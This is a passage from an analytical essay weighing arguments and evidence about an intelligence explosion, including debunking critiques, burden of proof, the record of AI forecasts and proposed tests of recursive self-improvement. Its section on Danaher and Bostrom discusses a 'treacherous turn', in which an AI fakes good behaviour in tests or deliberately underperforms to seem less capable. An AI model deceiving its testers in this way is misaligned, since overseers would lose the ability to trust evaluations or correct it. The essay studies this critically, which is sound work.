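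In sentence 3, Bostrom keeps the "if" and only asks us to consider a possibility. He would have dropped it if he had gone on to say that, since intelligent machines will be here by 2056, we must decide now what rights they should have. He gives too little evidence in the passage, but he doesn't make the shift that Nordmann describes.

Chalmers doesn't make this shift in his numbered argument either, because premises 2 and 3 begin with "if" and every line allows for defeaters. Others usually make it later, when they start from his conclusion and discuss how to govern an AI++ without asking how likely the three premises are.

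### Unlikely but serious outcomes

Ethicists who defend speculation reply that ignoring unlikely outcomes is also a value choice. Suppose that one danger has a 50% chance of doing 100 units of harm and another has a 1% chance of doing 10,000. The expected harm is 50 units from the first and 100 from the second. Someone who ignores the second because it's "too speculative" has decided that an unlikely great harm matters less than a likely small one. There may be good reasons for that decision, but they need to give them. Ethicists who wait until a technology exists may also be too late to influence its development.

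Speculation can be useful even if the imagined technology never arrives. *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines* (Michelfelder, 2011) argues that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask.

This reply makes probability more important. If we count everyone who might ever live, we can imagine a harm so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any suffering today. The same argument applies to any disaster we can't rule out, and we can't prepare for all of them. Nordmann is right that we can't infer how likely an outcome is from the size of the stakes.

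### A hundred people and a pool of worry

Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Dennett and McDermott answered that other dangers matter more. Both sides could be right, because a danger can deserve a hundred people's attention without being the most important one.

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, offer a more developed version of the worry about attention. They apply to threats the term "charisma", which the sociologist Max Weber used for a quality that makes people treat a leader as having exceptional powers. Conservationists face a similar problem, since people care much more about the Siberian tiger than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. In this analogy, Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator*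 films, corresponds to the tiger, and climate change corresponds to the mole-rat.

Agar and Vilaça accept that superintelligence is possible, but point out that many other terrible things are possible too. For example, no known law of physics prevents an alien battle fleet from arriving in 2030. They distinguish two causes of increased worry. An intrinsic cause is new evidence about the danger, such as a scientific report. An extrinsic cause, such as a well-made film, makes people more worried without giving them any evidence. They think ChatGPT was an intrinsic cause for worrying a bit more about superintelligence, but that some of the increase in worry had extrinsic causes.

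Their argument that this does harm comes from the psychologist Elke Weber, who says people have a "finite pool of worry". If so, worrying more about Skynet will make us worry less about the climate.

The evidence they give for this is thin. In the remark they quote, she is discussing attention, and says that people can process only a small amount of the information available to them. Worry might not be limited in the same way. Someone who reads about the dangers of superintelligence could become more worried about biased algorithms, or about global threats in general. A researcher could test this by showing one group an article about extinction from AI and another group an article on something unrelated, then asking both how worried they are about climate change. Agar and Vilaça cite no such experiment. They also apply a limit on individuals to humanity as a whole, even though they accept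 that people can divide the work, with some worrying about the climate and others looking for cancer treatments.

Even if the pool is finite, they haven't shown that we worry too much about superintelligence. To show that, they would need to estimate how likely it is and how soon it might come, and they say they offer no such analysis. An extrinsic cause can also bring our worry closer to the right level. They discuss the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, which made people more concerned about a real danger even though climate scientists don't take its sudden ice age seriously. Their argument doesn't rule out that the *Terminator* films did the same.

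The worry about attention is more convincing where space is limited, such as on a front page or in a parliament's timetable. A hundred researchers don't take up much of either, but a campaign to make the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority might take up a lot.

### When the origin of a belief matters

A debunking argument says that a belief is poorly supported because of how people came to hold it. Concluding that the belief is *false* would commit the genetic fallacy, because people can reach true beliefs for bad reasons. For example, a thief might shout "fire" to empty a shop, not knowing that it really is on fire.

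The origin of a claim matters most when we are relying on someone's word. Suppose you give superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then the head of an AI company predicts that it will. If she had a 90% chance of saying so when it's true and an 80% chance when it's false, your estimate should rise only to 22%. If the prediction came instead from an engineer with nothing to gain, who also had a 90% chance of making it when it's true but only a 30% chance when it's false, your estimate should rise to 43%. The executive's self-interest makes her prediction weak evidence for superintelligence, but not evidence against it.

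If she gives you an argument instead, with premises you can check, her interest matters much less. It still matters for any premise that rests on her own judgement, such as how quickly neuroscience will advance. Interests could also affect which arguments you hear. If everyone with money to spend on research wants the same answer, we should expect more arguments for that answer, whether or not it's true.

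### Belief as faith

Eden lists Proudfoot and a paper by Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello among the critics who see the singularity as a religious idea. The paper's title calls belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith instead of reason.

If calling belief in a singularity "faith" means that there are no good arguments for it, we can only check this by examining the arguments. The word would then describe the result of that examination and wouldn't be a further reason to reject the belief.

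The objection could also be that belief in an intelligence explosion resembles a religion. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, says that the idea of a singularity fuses religion with a love of technology, and notes that its critics call it "the rapture of the geeks". But the singularity he describes is Kurzweil's, in which people merge with machines and escape the limits of biology. Good's argument doesn't promise eternal life. A forecast of the end of the world can also resemble a religious prophecy and still be sound, for example if an asteroid is on course for Earth.

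The resemblance might still explain why some people are more confident than the evidence justifies. Someone who badly wants to live forever may accept a weak argument that they could. We can check for this by looking at how believers respond to criticism. Yudkowsky dropped his series of ever faster doublings as a technical argument within about two years, and Chalmers relied less on his evolutionary argument after learning about observation selection effects. Two people can't show how the whole movement responds, but neither of them treated his arguments as articles of faith.

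Grba's arguments vary widely in quality. He suggests that scientists' and engineers' fondness for science fiction may be a sign that they don't appreciate the real world. Even if true, this would be irrelevant to what machines can do. But he also complains that Bostrom calls superintelligence obviously plausible without explaining how it would first emerge. This is a fair complaint, and Chalmers tries to supply such an explanation with his premises.

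### A story that serves companies

The best-known debunking argument today is about money. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in *Noema*, O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He points out that some of the loudest warnings come from people building the systems, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. In his account, the warnings make these people look like humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps them attract investment and avoid democratic oversight. He adds that the public hears less about warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by algorithms.

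This is a good reason to discount what company heads predict, but it doesn't explain well where the idea came from, since Good published his argument half a century before OpenAI existed. O'Sullivan traces the idea through Good to John von Neumann in the 1950s, so commercial interest can at most explain why it spread. He also grants that its early advocates clarified questions about control and long-term risk.

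O'Sullivan's main case study is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. He concludes that the company was never about saving humanity. He may be right, but the episode is evidence about who controls OpenAI, not about whether machines can design better machines.

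His theory is also hard to test. He takes OpenAI's haste as a sign that it wants profit and dismisses its rival Anthropic's caution as "safety theatre", so it isn't clear what a company could do that would count against the theory. Even asking for regulation might not, since El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, accuses the dominant firms of posing as the only credible guardians of safety to escape competition and privacy laws.

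El Louadi calls the idea of existential risk from AI an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies, but a true warning can also distract people. His other evidence is more relevant to premise 3, and we can assess it without deciding whether anyone is using the idea as a distraction. He reports that yearly spending on research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a standard test of AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This would suggest diminishing returns, except that scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

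O'Sullivan's best point is that executives who say human-level AI is coming whether we like it or not present their own decisions as a force of nature. This counts against Danaher's inevitability thesis, that people can't avoid creating an unfriendly AI+, but not against Chalmers, who treats a decision not to build such machines as a defeater.

### What a review of 81 papers found

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's critique to research on AI as a threat to humanity. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They were looking for assumptions that authors make without defending them, only some of which Chalmers's argument needs.

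| What Bareis and colleagues found | Does Chalmers's argument need it? |
|---|---|
| Many papers compare machines with humans and treat success at games and tests as progress towards general ability | It needs the comparison with humans, but not the claim about games and tests |
| Many assume that AI will become conscious, sentient or autonomous, with little evidence | No, because he defines intelligence by behaviour |
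| Many calculate probabilities or dates for a catastrophe | No, although anyone who wants to know how likely his conclusion is has to estimate something |
| Some expect people to lose control suddenly | No, since he allows decades for each of the later stages |
| Almost none discuss the chips, money, data centres and politics that AI depends on | Partly, since premise 3 needs resources to last or their loss to count as a defeater |

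The last finding is the most serious. It supports Thorstad's complaint about bottlenecks, and Bareis and colleagues name his paper as one of the few exceptions. But a gap in 81 papers doesn't show that all research on the subject has the same gap. Bareis and colleagues searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", so their sample is about danger and not specifically about an intelligence explosion. They also left out books, blogs and preprints, where much of the debate takes place. The economists who study recursive self-improvement, for example, include the supply of chips in their models.

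The review is less useful for judging how common these assumptions are, because Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many papers" or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts. They also object that calculated probabilities make claims about the future seem more precise and objective than they are. This is sometimes true, but figures also let readers catch mistakes, such as those in *AI Survival Stories*.

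Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are mostly "wishful worries", another writer's term for problems that would be nicer to have than our actual ones. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which shows that many authors failed to defend the plausibility of their scenarios, but not that nobody could. They also say that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. If so, a literature review can't show that they are merely wishful worries.

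### Eden's defence of the debate

Ten years earlier, Eden had complained that critics were trying to rule the whole subject out of discussion. One American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" for expressing concern about AI. He thought many such attacks missed their target, and described several misreadings:

- *Attacking film plots.* Critics refute *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and think they have refuted the researchers, most of whom reject the idea of a robot uprising.
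- *Expecting malice.* The serious worry is about indifference. Sea minks died out because people hunted them, not because anyone set out to exterminate the species.
- *Confusing two singularities.* Critics mix up superintelligent machines with enhanced human brains.
- *Treating concern as hostility to technology.* Biologists once agreed to a voluntary halt on certain experiments in genetic engineering. They wrote safety guidelines, and the research continued.

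Agar and Vilaça come close to the first of these. They argue that a language model is very unlikely to find the codes for America's nuclear weapons in its training data, because nobody posts them on Reddit. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who fears an AI like Skynet, which starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films, but it has little bearing on whether an AI+ could design an AI++.

Eden's list of misreadings helps us set aside some bad objections, but it gives us no reason to accept any of Chalmers's premises. Most of the misreadings are about what a superintelligence would do, so they concern Danaher's unfriendliness thesis.

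He also reports that no participant in two conference sessions on the singularity, in 2009 and 2010, argued that we should ignore the risks of AI. That isn't surprising, since people who think a subject is worthless rarely attend sessions on it. He had better evidence in the book he and his co-editors published in 2013. They invited known critics to write a rebuttal to each essay, and most of the rival camps were evidently able to have a reasoned argument.

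### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics, like proponents, have professional interests in this debate. Two sceptical papers recommend more of the kind of work that their authors do. Agar and Vilaça conclude that humanities scholars are well placed to draw attention to neglected threats, and Bareis and colleagues, who study the social effects of technology, find that the field needs more insights from the humanities and social sciences. Among proponents, Eden made the case for taking the singularity seriously while working for a think tank that studied it.

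Financial interests can also encourage doubt about superintelligence. A company that wants to sell AI without restrictions benefits if the public thinks the dangers are science fiction. And many people have a personal reason to hope that machines will never do their jobs better than they can, which could make a weak objection look strong to them.

None of this shows that the sceptics are wrong, just as the fact that Altman has investors doesn't show that Good was wrong. But we should treat unsupported scepticism with the same caution as an executive's forecast. Someone who calls every warning about AI a marketing trick would do so whether or not the warnings were sound, so we learn very little from the claim. We can check Thorstad's figures on research productivity, however, without knowing anything about his motives.

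## Burden of proof and the record of past predictions

People who agree that the evidence about superintelligence is inconclusive can still disagree about the burden of proof, which is the question of who has to produce the evidence and what everyone should believe until they do. Some say we should assume an intelligence explosion won't happen because nobody has shown that it will, while others say we should prepare for one because nobody has ruled it out. The record of past forecasts also matters, because both sides ask us to trust their judgement on questions the evidence doesn't settle.

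### Extraordinary claims

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on advocates of an intelligence explosion. Before he gives any evidence that growth will slow, he appeals to the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He counts a claim as extraordinary if it is improbable before we consider the evidence for it, and he thinks sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in machine intelligence meets that definition. He therefore thinks advocates must do more than show that such growth is physically possible or offer "a few suggestive considerations". Until they do, he thinks we should give the hypothesis a low credence.

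Defined this way, the principle follows from probability theory, which also tells us how much evidence is needed. Suppose your credence in an intelligence explosion is 1%, and you learn something that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it's false. Imagine 1,000 hypotheses like this one, 10 of them true and 990 false. If this kind of evidence turns up for 80% of the true ones and 8% of the false ones, it turns up for 8 true hypotheses and about 79 false ones. Your credence should therefore rise to 8 in 87, or about 9%.

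Odds make this calculation quicker. A credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 99. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength brings them to 100 to 99, just over 50%, and a third such piece brings your credence to 91%. If you had started at one in a million, all three would bring you to only 0.1%. Even impressive-looking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

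Nobody should object to the principle itself, but the claim that the prior is low is disputed. Thorstad supports this claim by pointing to the unusual growth rates that advocates expect. The version he attacks does involve unusual growth rates, but Chalmers's version needs much less growth, so it can have a higher prior. Thorstad also says it should be uncontroversial that the strong hypothesis is false. A lack of good arguments for the hypothesis wouldn't justify that by itself, because someone who started at 50% probability and heard only bad arguments would still be at 50%.

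### Unusual compared with what?

To call something unusual, we have to compare it with other things, and the verdict can depend on which ones we choose.

| Comparison class | What happened in those cases | What it suggests about an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Past inventions | People improved them, usually with growing effort, and none designed its own successor | It would be extraordinary |
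| Economic growth | Growth sped up enormously a few times | Another jump wouldn't be surprising |
| The emergence of humans | A new kind of designer overtook evolution | Something could overtake us quickly |
| Prophecies of a new world | They failed | We can ignore it |

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008. In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson (2008) listed what would determine how much, and how soon, people need to worry about an AI's goals. Yudkowsky accepted the list but wanted to add "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this, and didn't see why AI systems would gain a bigger advantage than teams of people with tools.

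In a later post, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Evidence eleven times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false would move someone from 1% to 10%, so the gap is smaller than the tone of such debates might suggest.

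Hanson's comparison class is earlier jumps in growth. On his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each era therefore grew roughly 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. A further jump of that size would have the economy doubling every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's own estimate was a week to a month.)

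Three jumps are a small sample, and the series switches from brain size to population to economic output. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, calls the evidence for the earliest eras very speculative. Anyone who uses economic growth as the comparison must also choose a model of it. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises his 1998 paper on investment, in which historical trends put explosive growth roughly a century and a half away. Ten years later, he concluded from the series of jumps that the next one was perhaps already overdue.

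Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, test patterns like Hanson's by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The ancient Greeks might have started a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have had little coal. If such small changes could have moved the jumps in growth by centuries, the dates of those jumps are weak evidence of when to expect the next one. Hanson could reply that the jumps would still have happened at some point, so the test weakens the claim that a jump is due more than the claim that growth sometimes jumps.

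Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the shift from evolution to human design, and concludes that people who expect things to continue roughly as before will be badly wrong. But in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he also explains why he distrusts arguing from such comparisons, which he calls "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the cases they had chosen.

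The "outside view" means predicting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the present one. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI differs too much from any past case for this method. It works well for homework, because there are many similar essays and roughly the same causes affect each one. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. For self-improving AI, Yudkowsky would rather reason about causes, even if the conclusions are vague. For example, if the engineers behind Moore's law thought a million times faster, he would expect progress to speed up, but he wouldn't claim to know by how much.

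Hanson denied that he was trying to end the discussion. He said the real issue was how well grounded each person's concepts were, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at how others had fared when they relied on concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". In the 2008 debate he had similarly argued that Yudkowsky had the burden of showing that his concepts were any good, because Yudkowsky had worked them out for himself, while economists had applied Hanson's to many different events.

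That was a fair request, but Hanson had a burden of proof too. Economists developed their concepts by studying economies in which people did all the research, so applying those concepts to machines that do the research also needs an argument. Hanson acknowledged that his series might not continue roughly as before, and gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half.

Nobody has to pick a single comparison class. Suppose you think that an intelligence explosion is probably like past inventions, and that only one invention in 1,000 would do anything so dramatic. But you give a 20% chance to its being more like the great transitions in growth or evolution, in which case you think it has a 25% chance of happening. Your prior is then

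0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 5.1%.

If you gave the transitions only a 4% chance of being the right comparison, your prior would be 1.1%. After the same tenfold evidence, the earlier prior rises to 35% and this one to 10%. Two people could therefore agree about the historical record and still reach very different probabilities. It would be more useful for them to argue about whether machines that do research would remove the causes that slowed earlier inventions than about who has the burden of proof.

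### When good behaviour stops being evidence

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher (2015) examines a case in which the evidence may be equally likely whether or not a claim is true. He starts from an old argument against the existence of God. A fawn dies slowly in a forest fire, and nobody sees it. The suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that we can't conclude the suffering is unnecessary just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding.

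Danaher finds the same reasoning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. An obvious way to avoid releasing a dangerous AI is to keep it in a sealed environment, test it many times, and let it out only if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent AI with hostile goals would understand what the tests were for. It would behave well until it was too strong for people to stop, and then turn on them. He calls this the treacherous turn. As in the argument about God, we can't infer what a far more intelligent being intends from how it behaves.

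Suppose that a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous and that a safe system always passes the test.

| What a dangerous system can do | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| It can't hide its aims | 10% | 2.4% |
| There is a 50% chance that it can hide them | 55% | 12% |
| It always hides them | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the test provides no evidence about whether a system is dangerous. In the middle row, it helps, but further tests would add little. Even if they caught every dangerous system that couldn't hide its aims, the remaining risk would be 11%, because dangerous systems that could hide their aims would pass every test.

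### What Danaher thinks this costs

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. If you find a badly injured child tied to a tree but can't tell whether terrible suffering serves a greater good, you can't tell whether you should help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar problem, although it affects only what we believe about AI. Bostrom says that an AI might also fail tests on purpose to seem less capable. If so, a dangerous AI could already exist. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might be biding its time.

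He sees two ways to respond. One is to treat this as a reductio, an argument that a view must be wrong because it leads to something absurd. Bostrom's idea is then a version of David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. We can't refute Hume, but we rightly ignore him in daily life, and we should likewise go on trusting careful tests of AI. The other response is to accept the conclusion and worry much more than Bostrom does. We should then stop all AI research and hope that no existing system is already dangerous. Pointing out the benefits of AI wouldn't help, because we couldn't tell whether an AI that seemed helpful would be good for us in the long run.

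Danaher doesn't choose between them. He concludes that people in this debate need to agree on how likely a scenario has to be before it counts, because merely possible scenarios seem to carry great weight at present.

Defenders of the treacherous turn have a good answer to the comparison with Hume's skepticism about induction. A hostile AI would have a reason to pass our tests and then turn on us once we depended on it, whereas the sun has no motive to mislead us. Doubting those tests is more like doubting accounts that a company prepared knowing auditors would read them. An investor can distrust the accounts without distrusting every inference from the past.

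They can also deny that they have to worry about Watson. Passing a friendliness test is weak evidence that a system is harmless if the system could fake the result, but we may have had little reason to think it could. Planning a long deception requires abilities that Watson showed no sign of having. Bostrom could object that a clever enough system would hide those abilities too. But that possibility also needs a prior probability, and the fact that a system might be hiding its abilities is not enough to justify a high one.

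Finally, defenders can look for evidence that is more likely if the system is hostile than if it isn't, or the reverse. They could test weaker versions that haven't yet learned to deceive, create situations in which a hostile system would have to give up something it wants in order to behave well, or examine how a system works internally. Bostrom expects a clever enough AI to defeat some of these methods, but whether it could is an empirical question. Each method that works even occasionally moves us up from the last row of the table.

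If failing a test would make you more worried, passing it has to make you at least slightly less worried, so defenders can't count both results as evidence of danger. Even if the possibility of a treacherous turn makes every test uninformative, that only leaves our estimate of the risk unchanged. In the last row the risk stays at 20% because it started there, and the argument gives no reason to start at 20%. Danaher suggests that a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough to take seriously given the stakes, but defenders still need other evidence that the risk is that high.

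The treacherous turn mostly concerns whether AI would be hostile, but the idea that an AI might play dumb could also distort the debate about an intelligence explosion. An advocate could explain away every sign of slow progress by saying the machines are hiding their abilities. Fast progress could then no longer support the hypothesis, because slow progress would no longer count against it.

### The dates that advocates gave

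Chalmers lists some well-known predictions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021, and both were wrong. Yudkowsky, who had extrapolated from hardware trends, later marked his article "obsolete". Chalmers thinks hardware trends are a poor guide because the main obstacle is finding the right algorithms. Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence was 2005 to 2030, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, so in late 2026 neither deadline has passed.

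Chalmers's own forecasts are more cautious and harder to check. He said that human-level AI would probably arrive by 2100, but that he would be surprised to see it before about 2040. If it arrived in 2030, he wouldn't exactly be wrong, since he didn't say how unlikely he thought that was.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) searched for predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012 and found 95 that gave a date. Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in 2012, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the main results in a 2014 paper. The dates were widely scattered, and over a third of them were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

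That result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't identify who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction. One label, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Some people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

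Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with better groups, which Grace published:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ in their predictions, though the data are sparse. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that edited the same dataset, found that among predictions since 2000 the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show which group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, and the comparison included only 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that dates given in surveys tend to be about ten years later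 than those in public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more eager to publish them.

Even recording the predictions took some judgement. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong describes having to decide whether "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. The dataset also includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

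People sometimes joke that AI is always twenty years away. If people would say "twenty years" whether or not it was true, we would learn nothing from their predictions. AI Impacts' dataset of past predictions doesn't establish that people do this. Predictions from before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead, but AI Impacts notes that most were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity isn't surprising.

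### How to grade a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues also propose a method for judging a prediction before anyone knows whether it will come true. In outline:

1. Decide what kind of prediction it is. It may give a date, say what will follow if something else happens, set out a plan, or make a general claim about the field.
2. Identify what supports it, such as a causal model, a trend, similar past cases, a philosophical argument or someone's judgement.
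3. Turn it into a claim that events could show to be false.
4. Look for hidden assumptions, for example by imagining a different history.
5. Check it against whatever evidence exists.
6. Where it still rests on judgement, ask whether people tend to have good judgement about questions of that kind.

The third step can narrow a sweeping claim. Lucas argued that minds can't be machines, but Armstrong and colleagues take from his argument only the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. Their sixth step draws on research showing that experts do well when tasks repeat, feedback comes quickly and they can break a problem into parts. AI forecasters get hardly any feedback, but they can break the problem into parts, as Chalmers does with his premises.

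Armstrong and colleagues tried the method on famous cases. In 1955, the organisers of a workshop at Dartmouth College proposed that ten people could make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves. The organisers were leading experts and their plan was sensible, yet the work took far longer. Dreyfus was an outsider, and his 1965 criticism of AI looked much less trustworthy. But he correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that ambiguous language would be a serious obstacle. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it would have been reasonable at the time to trust the organisers over Dreyfus, even though he turned out to be more accurate.

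Researchers asked nine volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book. The volunteers made 531 assessments, working in random order so that they couldn't pick the easy predictions. They rated 42% true or weakly true, even though predictions had until 2011 to come true. The researchers found this impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had given himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. He seems to have been better at extending trends in computing than at judging his own success, which is a good reason to look at his model and ignore his confidence.

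### When sceptics were wrong

Dreyfus also overstated his case when he suggested, in the same 1965 paper, that digital computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines. Digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and translated between languages. Some later doubts also became outdated quickly. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included making machines use language, but few people would say that about language today.

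While Good and Yudkowsky expected too much too soon, some recent forecasts seem to have been too low. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But benchmarks don't measure whether machines can design better machines, so these results don't show that the same experts are wrong about an intelligence explosion.

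Sceptics can also build a good record too easily. Anyone who predicted every January from 1960 to 2000 that no ultraintelligent machine would appear that year was right all 41 times. They would have been right whether or not Good's argument was sound, so their success is no evidence against it. We need probabilistic forecasts of events that could have gone either way to compare the two sides fairly.

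### What the missed dates show

Good's date was wrong because nobody had built a machine more intelligent than people by 2000. But his loop couldn't start without such a machine, so the missed date doesn't show whether the loop would work. Similarly, if someone predicts that a new drug will be ready by 2000 and will cure a disease, and nobody has managed to make it by then, the date was wrong, but we still don't know whether the drug would work.

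Good's missed date has some bearing on the loop. If the first step was harder than he thought, intelligence may be hard to build in general, and the later steps may be harder too. The miss also gives us less reason to trust his judgement where he offers no argument. But it's much stronger evidence about premise 1, mainly about versions with a short time limit. A correct prediction would be limited in the same way, since human-level AI by 2030 would prove Kurzweil right without showing that AI+ leads to AI++.

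The record matters more for premises 2 and 3, because the words "soon after" make each premise a forecast about timing as well as a claim about what machines can do. Nobody has been able to check a forecast of how long it takes to get from AI+ to AI++. People have been wrong by decades about how long it would take to reach human-level AI, a problem they could at least work on. They could easily be as wrong about the later steps, which might take much longer than the decades Chalmers allows or much less time than anyone is ready for.

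## What measurements can show about AI improving AI

In 2016, Nick Bostrom spoke about superintelligence at a large AI conference in Phoenix. On the panel that followed, Oren Etzioni, director of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data. According to Conitzer, who attended the conference, Etzioni quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the hypothesis.

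There is now plenty of data on AI systems that help build AI systems, but most of it doesn't answer Dietterich's question. In November 2026, Conitzer wrote that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do anytime soon. He was much less sure about recursive self-improvement. He thought his own trial mostly showed that AI can automate many of the necessary steps, not that it can come up with radically new ideas. He added that such ideas may not be necessary. Researchers sometimes find a good idea by trying many things, and because size matters so much in language models, a few better algorithms might be enough for an AI to train a larger and more powerful model than itself.

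Conitzer thinks the deeper disagreement in his October working group was about what would happen if recursive self-improvement took off, rather than about what the term means. Some seemed to imagine a much stronger version of today's AI, which would easily hack systems and prove theorems but stay mostly in the digital world. Others imagined AI that runs robot factories and sends out space probes, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. In the most extreme case, people couldn't understand what the AI was doing at all, so asking for their opinion would be pointless.

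Only the last of these clearly matches Chalmers's AI++. Even very large gains on tests of hacking and theorem-proving therefore might not show that an AI++ exists.

### An observation for each premise

The equivalence premise is that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person. A system that could take over ordinary office jobs in many fields for months at a time, including the vague instructions and unfamiliar problems, would be strong evidence for it. Confidence in the premise should fall if companies keep multiplying their computing power for a decade and every new system still fails at the same kinds of task. It shouldn't fall far, because Chalmers allows centuries for such AI to arrive.

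To assess the extension premise, that AI+ will soon follow AI, we can measure how long AI systems took to go from average human performance to better than the best human at individual skills. Short times in many fields would raise confidence in the premise. Confidence should fall if systems that learn from human work keep stopping just below the best people in their field. Games aren't very good evidence, because a program can play against itself millions of times and gets a clear result each time.

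The amplification premise, that AI++ will soon follow AI+, is the hardest to test because nobody has an AI+. But researchers could test the proportionality thesis on weaker systems:

1. Take two AI systems, one clearly better at AI research than the other.
2. Give each the same computing power, data and time, and ask it to build the best successor it can.
3. Compare how good the two successors are at AI research.
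4. Repeat the test with the successors as the designers.

The result supports the thesis if the better designer's successor leads the other successor by at least as large a proportion as its designer led the other designer. It counts against the thesis if the two successors are about equally good. The fourth step matters because the first rounds can't show whether the gains will level off. The researchers would also have to choose a scale for research ability in advance.

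Conitzer's trial was a crude version of one round with a single designer. A proper test needs much more computing power, which few people outside the leading companies have. A test that needs less would have both systems try to improve the training code for the same small model. This would show which is better at that job, but not whether either can build a better designer.

### Four quantities

Discussions of AI research often run together four quantities, each of which can be high while the next stays low.

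| Quantity | Question | Why a high value doesn't guarantee the next |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Which research tasks can AI do? | The company may not use AI for them |
| Share of the work | How much of the research does AI do? | People may spend as long checking the work as they used to spend doing it |
| Speed-up | How much faster is research than it would be without AI? | Research may get faster once and then stay at the new speed |
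| Self-feeding speed-up | Does each gain in speed lead to another? | (This is the last one, but it can still stop at a limit) |

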